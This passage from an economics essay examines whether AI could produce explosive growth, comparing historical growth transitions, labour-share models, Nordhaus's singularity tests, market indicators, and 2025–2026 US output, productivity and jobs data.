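| UK, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 | 0.07% | 1.02% | 15-fold | 29% | 2.95% |
| Before industry and modern times | 0.01% | 2% | 200-fold | 400% | 3.99% |

Multiplication gives anything from 7% to 400%, depending on the dates. Addition gives a much narrower range, which includes Clancy's 2.8%. But nothing in the data shows that growth rates should change by addition, and in both Hanson's and Roodman's models they change by multiplication.

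Clancy's yardstick is open to question because much of the yearly variation before industry came from harvests. If a bad harvest cut output by 5% and a normal one restored it the next year, the second year showed growth of about 5%, but people were no better off than before the bad harvest. At 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, by contrast, income per person rose by nearly 90%. Someone who had lived through many good harvests had not seen a rise like that. Part of Britain's long-run improvement may even have come from bad years becoming rarer and milder, in which case the yardstick itself was changing.

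Measurement error also affects the result. Historians have to estimate output in a year such as 1300 from scattered records, and their errors look like real ups and downs. If half of the measured variance (the square of the standard deviation) were error, the real standard deviation would be 71% of the measured one. Clancy's result would then rise from 2.8% to about 3.1%, assuming growth starts at 2%. If three-quarters were error, it would rise to 3.6%.

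These corrections raise the answer, but not to anywhere near 20%. For Clancy's method to give 20%, growth would have to vary about 19 times as much today as it did before industrialization. Averaging growth over several decades would remove most of the effect of harvests, but it would not give a large figure either, because frontier growth has also been very steady over such periods.

The more serious problem is that normal variation in one kind of economy doesn't limit how fast another kind can grow. Around 1820, nobody could have used records of how much bad weather delayed stagecoaches to predict how fast a train could go. If AI removed the main obstacle to growth, past variation around 2% would be of little use in predicting the new rate. Clancy's 2.8% is therefore better understood as a measure of how unusual the Industrial Revolution was than as a forecast of AI's effect on growth.

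Clancy's argument still weakens the reply about incredulity in the 1700s, though people can find the results of growth incredible even when the yearly rate sounds ordinary. Macaulay expected his readers to think his picture of Britain in 1930 insane, yet growth of 1.02% a year multiplies income by only 2.8 in a century. Growth of 20% a year would multiply it by 6.2 in a decade. If readers in 1830 doubted the smaller, slower change, their mistake shows that scepticism can be wrong, but it doesn't make a much larger change likely.

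Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) says that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Clancy's equivalent of the Industrial Revolution would add slightly less, but the boost would last. The same essay compares the 15.4% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario with the pace that transformed China from a poor farming society in about 25 years. A large economy can therefore change very fast, but China did so by catching up with richer ones, which the United States cannot do.

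### Escaping the limits of land and labour

Comparisons of growth rates leave out why the rates changed. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as industrialization did for the world. A central reason to think it could is that firms could build more AI workers as output grew, while the number of human workers does not respond to output in this way.

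Land limited farming societies in a similar way, until coal and steam engines took over some of its uses.

Solow's model gives a simple formula for the limit that labour sets today. If labour's share of income stays constant and investment has had time to catch up, then

growth in output per person = productivity growth / labour's share of income

The table uses an assumed productivity growth rate of 1.2% a year throughout, meaning that the same workers and machines can produce 1.2% more each year. Better techniques raise output, people invest part of the gain in more machines, and those machines raise output again. When production depends less on labour, each round of investment adds more output.

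| Labour's share of income | Growth in output per person |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 45% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 4% | 30% |

Kremer's rule for how many people a Malthusian society can support follows the same logic, with land in place of labour. Making land less important would let both population and output grow faster.

The table supports the analogy, but halving labour's share only doubles growth, so growth reaches 30% only when that share is close to zero. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour's share falls to 45%, which gives lasting growth of 2.7% in this formula. The scenario's 15% growth comes mostly from the transition itself. AI that also did research could have a larger effect, because faster productivity growth would raise every growth rate in the table.

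Models built for modern economies support a similar conclusion. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income, even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. Galor's *The Third Great Transition* (2026) describes a shift from innovation that depends on humans to autonomous innovation driven by AI.

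The analogy may fail because people do a much wider range of things than land did. Coal could replace land in a few large uses, especially growing firewood, whereas AI would have to take over thousands of kinds of work. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the tasks not yet automated, or "weak links", would limit any explosion in growth.

Britain still depended on land for its food, but as people grew richer they spent a smaller share of their income on food, so scarce land no longer held back most of the economy. Whether scarce labour could likewise stop holding back most of the economy depends on what people want once machine-made goods are cheap. People can eat only so much, but they may keep wanting more care, teaching or live entertainment from other people. If they do, the Baumol effect will keep labour important.

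Machines were already replacing workers during industrialization, so it was also not simply an escape from the limits of land. In England during the Napoleonic Wars, when more than 10% of men served in the armed forces, places that lost more men to recruitment adopted more labour-saving machines (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026, *Fighting for Growth*).

Voth and his co-authors tested whether the shortage of workers led people to adopt machines. They used the fact that warships could reach some stretches of coast more easily than others, which affected how many men the navy recruited but had nothing to do with local demand for machines. The results suggest that it did, and the effect seems to have been larger where mechanical skills were abundant.

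These findings can support either side. They show that firms replace labour with machines when they have a strong reason to do so and people who know how to use the machines. But two centuries of such replacement did not push frontier growth much above 2% a year, so to raise growth well above that rate, AI would have to replace labour much faster or much more completely than earlier machines did.

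A decline in the importance of labour would affect people's incomes differently from the earlier decline in the importance of land. When land became less important, landlords lost part of their share of income, but most people lived on wages, which eventually rose. If labour became less important, most people's main source of income would be at risk. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output. Voters might therefore demand limits on automation.

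Removing one limit can also expose another. An economy that needed no workers would still need energy, minerals and places to put its machines. Suppose these natural resources earned 10% of income and people could not produce more of them. With resources in labour's place, the formula gives growth of 12%, so land in a broad sense would again limit growth. Solar panels or mines in new places might relax this limit, but only as fast as people or machines could build them.

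If the analogy holds, the change could also be slow. Coal supplied half of England's energy about a century before productivity growth reached 5% a decade, and for most of that time it provided heat but little motion. AI has similarly advanced much further in mental work than in physical work. But the delay could be much shorter this time, because firms can copy software almost at once, while every mine and steam engine had to be built separately.

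Farming fits the pattern less well, because it seems to have sped up growth even though it made people more dependent on particular pieces of land. Industry is therefore the only clear example of an economy growing much faster after it escaped its main limit.

### How evidence about AI changes the starting point

The number of transitions since farming began gives someone who had dismissed a new one as practically impossible a reason to put its chance by 2100 at between about 1% and 30%. I would not treat either figure as precise, and neither uses any evidence about AI.

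Suppose today's AI progress is five times as likely in a world heading for a transition by 2100 as in one that is not. A forecaster who starts with an 18% chance of a transition should then move to about 53%, while one who starts at 1.2% should move only to about 6%. To reach even odds, the first needs evidence about four times as likely in a world heading for a transition, and the second needs evidence about 80 times as likely. The factor of five is invented, and estimating the real one requires judging how far AI can replace labour and what would hold growth back afterwards.

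It may be easier to estimate separately whether AI will be able to do nearly all human work and whether such AI would bring explosive growth. Suppose two forecasters both see a 40% chance of such AI by 2100, and almost no chance of explosive growth without it. If one thinks such AI would have a 50% chance of bringing explosive growth and the other thinks 10%, their overall estimates are about 20% and 4%. AI research bears mainly on the chance of developing such AI, and economic history on the chance that it would bring explosive growth. But no past economy has run without human labour, and the closest precedent is Britain's partial escape from the limits of land.

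## How a new growth wave would show up in the data

Total output responds late to a new growth wave, so the wave may be well under way by the time output clearly grows faster. This is a problem for forecasters who may want to wait and see whether growth speeds up because economic history supports a wide range of estimates.

### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose AI produces 0.1% of an economy's output, and that AI output doubles every year while all other output grows by 2% a year. Total growth each year is then the average of 100% and 2%, weighted by each part's share of output at the start of the year.

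| Year | AI's share of output at the end of the year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 10% | 7.3% |
| 8 | 18% | 11.8% |
| 9 | 30% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 46% | 31.4% |

Growth stays below 3% for four years. In the fifth it reaches 3.4%, which is ordinary for a good year, and five years later it passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth. If AI's output grew by only 20% a year, total growth in the third year would be 2.0% instead of 2.4%. Official estimates of American growth often change by more than this 0.4-point difference within a few months.

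The example assumes that the price of AI's output stays constant. If the price halved whenever the quantity doubled, AI's share of spending would stay at 0.1%, and AI would never add more than about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

The American information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, is small but growing fast. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But the sector has only 1.8% of the country's jobs, and its output per worker had already grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. If the sector produces 5% of national output, for example, the six points above that average add only 0.3 points to national growth. Data centres also need few staff,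 so part of the gain may come from building more of them rather than from AI making workers more productive.

Growth also varies for reasons unrelated to AI. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares estimates of how much AI will add to yearly productivity growth. How long each effect would take to detect depends on how much growth normally varies. If productivity growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, the average over n years has a typical error of 1.5/√n points, and a rise needs to be about twice that size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

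| Estimate | Points added per year | Years before it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 1,800 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 0.12 | 600 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 0.51 | 35 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 19 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2.10 | 2 |

If AI's effect is as small as Acemoglu estimates, nobody will ever find it in the national totals. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect an effect ten times as large, but even that would take about two decades to confirm.

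### Effects that could come before faster growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that output would be a poor guide to the timing of AI's effects even without these problems. He mainly wants to predict the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI capabilities would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two may depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays, so either could come first.

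An AI system that cost $10,000 for every hour of thought would be too expensive to replace most workers, but a government could afford it. Speeding up the world economy would mean designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years. Seizing political or military power can be quicker, and Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés needed only two years to conquer Mexico. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case it would add little to output.

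Kokotajlo cites European conquest as his historical precedent. By 1700, European empires ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend.

He doesn't consider these arguments conclusive, and accepts that growth could speed up first. They still count against the claim that transformative AI must be more than five years away because it would otherwise have raised growth already. But they are mostly about who controls AI and how dangerous it is. Someone who wants to know whether AI will cause an economic boom still has to look at output eventually.

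### When someone could have noticed industrial growth

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay disputed the claim about 1700. The commenter thought European growth was already extraordinary by then and gave these rates of population growth.

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

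Kokotajlo replied with a series for world output, which grew by 0.40% a year in the half-century to 1700. That was faster than in any earlier period except the half-century to 1350, whose growth he attributed to recovery from disasters. So 1700 is the earliest that an observer might have begun to suspect a new era. He also argued that growth of 0.14% was not unusually fast, since several earlier centuries had seen similar rates.

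The reader answered that sustaining such growth for 500 years was unusual. At 0.14% a year, population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE, but the usual estimates imply roughly 50-fold. The period from 1000 to 1500 is also long enough to include both the disasters and the recoveries, so recovery cannot explain the growth. Kokotajlo conceded that his imagined observer now seemed "pretty silly" and that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

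He may have conceded too much. Both were using estimates that nobody had in 1700, and it is hard to trust a series in which medieval output grew fastest in the half-century that ended with the Black Death. England's population was also no higher in 1630 than in 1300, which means much of its growth after 1500 was recovery from the plague. In the 1690s, Gregory King still expected the population to take about 600 years to double again.

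Kokotajlo also imagined a modern equivalent, in which the economy doubles in seven years after a pandemic or a slump. This requires growth of 10% a year, which economists in his scenario can credibly attribute to catch-up and noise until about the fifth year. Modern economists have quarterly figures and are used to much steadier growth, so they would notice the change far sooner, though they might still argue for years about its cause.

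### Nordhaus's six tests

If total output is a late signal, other measures might change earlier. Nordhaus looked for measures that should change as an economy approaches a singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year.

Whether growth surges depends on how easily computers can replace workers and other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, replacement is easy enough that firms use more and more computers as they get cheaper, and the fixed supply of workers stops holding back growth. In one simulation, Nordhaus keeps the number of workers constant, makes capital 10% more effective each year and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth rises sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20% at about the time that capital's share of national income (everything that doesn't go to workers) passes 80%.

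The table gives the results from the January 2017 version of the paper. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and machines cannot explain.

| What to measure | Sign of a coming acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous, because estimates are close to 1 |
| Total factor productivity | Growth speeds up | Negative, because growth peaked in the 1950s |
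| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 80% and beyond | Positive, but would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital compared with output | Rises faster and faster | Negative, because the ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 |
| Computers, software and other information capital as a share of all capital | Rises toward 100% | Positive, but would take more than a century to reach 80% |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeds up, revealing gains that statistics miss elsewhere | Negative |

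Nordhaus also tested whether people spend more on things that get cheaper. In data on 89 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share of spending, which lowered growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology gained share, but the overall pattern suggests that falling prices could limit how much AI adds to growth, as in the case where AI's price halves.

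The two distant dates are the weakest part of the analysis because they extend recent trends, which an acceleration would change. In the example where the sector doubles every year, AI's share rises by an average of 0.34 percentage points a year over the first four years. At that pace it would take another 130 years to reach 46%, but it reaches that level in six more years.

In the latest data, capital's share appears to be roughly following its old trend. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. That leaves 47.3% for capital. If capital's share rises by 0.47 points a year, as in Nordhaus's projection, it will reach 80% in about 70 years, close to his original date.

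### An updated set of indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. It drops the ratio of capital to output because a transformation could raise or lower it. The ratio would rise if companies accumulated machines before those machines produced much, and fall if each machine later produced far more.

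The lab compares each indicator with what ordinary variation around its 2010 level would produce. A value higher than 80% of simulated outcomes counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, the ratings were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
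| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software compared with research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; energy use; two measures of how far industries can produce without labour |

Six of the 12 indicators rate as mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if the indicators were independent. But they overlap, and three of the six concern computers and software. Both strong ratings are for measures that were already rising before modern AI. The lab compares them with their 2010 level, not their earlier trend, so the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this method deliberately, because a lasting trend toward capital might be part of a slow transformation. It still sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

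### Interest rates and investment

Financial markets could respond before the economy does, because prices depend on what investors expect. One sign would be higher real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a formal version of this argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025). More productive machines would also raise rates, because companies would compete to borrow money to buy them.

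Real interest rates would be very high if everyone were sure that growth would soon reach 30%, but a modest chance of such growth raises them much less. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to savers once they are twice as rich. Ten years of 2% growth makes them 22% richer, while ten years of 30% growth makes them nearly 14 times as rich. If savers see a 10% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expect 2%, money they will receive in ten years is worth about 9% less to them now than if they were sure of 2% growth. The ten-year interest rate then rises by only about one percentage point.

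The rate on ten-year American government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says that most people attribute the bulk of this rise to AI spending. Baker is not convinced, and suggests that investors may just expect the central bank to keep its own rate higher. Higher expected inflation could also raise the bond rate without changing the real rate. Even a clear rise in real rates would not prove that investors expected a boom, because people would save less whether they expected a boom or feared a catastrophe.

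Investment is easier to observe. According to Windfall Trust, the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, and the Wachter study projects that this will reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States.

This spending shows that the companies expect a large return, but it also makes output figures harder to interpret. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later finds a use for it. An investment boom can therefore raise growth before AI has done much work, and growth can fall again when construction slows. Some of the money buys imported chips, which do not count as American output. Baker adds that AI is drawing construction workers away from other projects, and that construction other than data centres has been falling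 since the start of 2025.

### Productivity that dips first and gains that nobody counts

New technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 units, because national accounts treat much of the redesign work as a cost and don't count the new procedures as output. Once the redesign is finished, the 100 workers produce 120 units. Measured productivity first falls by 10% and then rises by 33%, although the firm is only 20% more productive than when it started.

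The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the United States has reached the rising part. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He argued that output had kept growing at a healthy pace while employers added only 181,000 jobs all year. Fortune cited forecasts of 3.7% economic growth for the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure is now 0.2%, which weakens his case considerably.

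Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Federal Reserve research that attributes much of that improvement to investment and heavier use of existing equipment and workers.

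The J-curve is a sensible explanation for disappointing figures, but a technology that never pays off would produce the same dip. Evidence on how people use AI can help tell these cases apart. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. But only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. There is a lot of room for later gains, but these figures don't show that they will come.

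Recorded output also leaves out some benefits. If someone pays $20 for an AI subscription but would have paid $200, output includes the $20 but not the other $180 of benefit. If the subscription replaces $500 of legal advice, recorded output may even fall, unless statisticians treat the subscription as the same service at a lower price. People could become noticeably better off while recorded growth stayed at 2%.

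Such gains are hard to measure because researchers have to ask people what they would pay for something or accept to give it up. These gains also cannot explain every disappointing figure. When AI helps a factory make cheaper cars, the benefit should appear in the output of cars even if nobody measures the AI's own work correctly. This is why Nordhaus looked for hidden gains in other industries.

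### American growth and AI progress in 2026

AI has improved very quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and AI models that complete longer and longer software tasks. They also cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year. Solving a mathematical problem may be an important sign of what AI can do, but by itself it adds almost nothing to economic output.

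The next table shows US output growth in each of four quarters, as an annual rate. A rate of 4.3% means that output rose by about 1.1% in three months and would grow by 4.3% in a year at that pace. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts the recent history.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
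|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | – | 0.2% |
| January to March 2026 | – | 2.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| July to September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth of 1.5%, which was later revised to 2.2%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth estimate for the latest quarter by 0.9 percentage points, mainly because of higher investment and consumer spending. Both revisions are larger than AI's total contribution to growth in the third year of the doubling example. Over the whole year, growth was about 2.2%, close to its usual rate.

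People who expect a productivity boom and people who doubt it can both cite official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it rose by only 2.4%, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Over the same year, productivity rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

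Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). If machines were replacing workers, one would expect strong output and weak hiring. But widespread replacement should also raise unemployment, which fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A shortage of people looking for work could explain both the weak hiring and the low unemployment. One month of job figures is also weak evidence, since the government had just removed 78,000 jobs from its estimates for the previous two months.

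Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed in May that average growth and low unemployment seem to fit the view of AI as a normal technology. They fit both that view and the first few years of the doubling example, when growth is between 2.1% and 2.7%. The growth and unemployment figures are evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the whole economy, but they are little help in predicting growth in the 2030s. Even if growth reaches 4% in 2027, the cause could be a temporary investment boom.

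AI's own contribution to growth would be a more useful early sign. In the doubling example, it rises from 0.1 points in the first year to 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.4, whereas the contribution of an ordinary technology would level off much sooner. To measure it, economists would have to separate the value of AI's work from spending on data centres and from everything else that affects productivity. So far they agree only that the contribution is small, which is also true at the start of the example.
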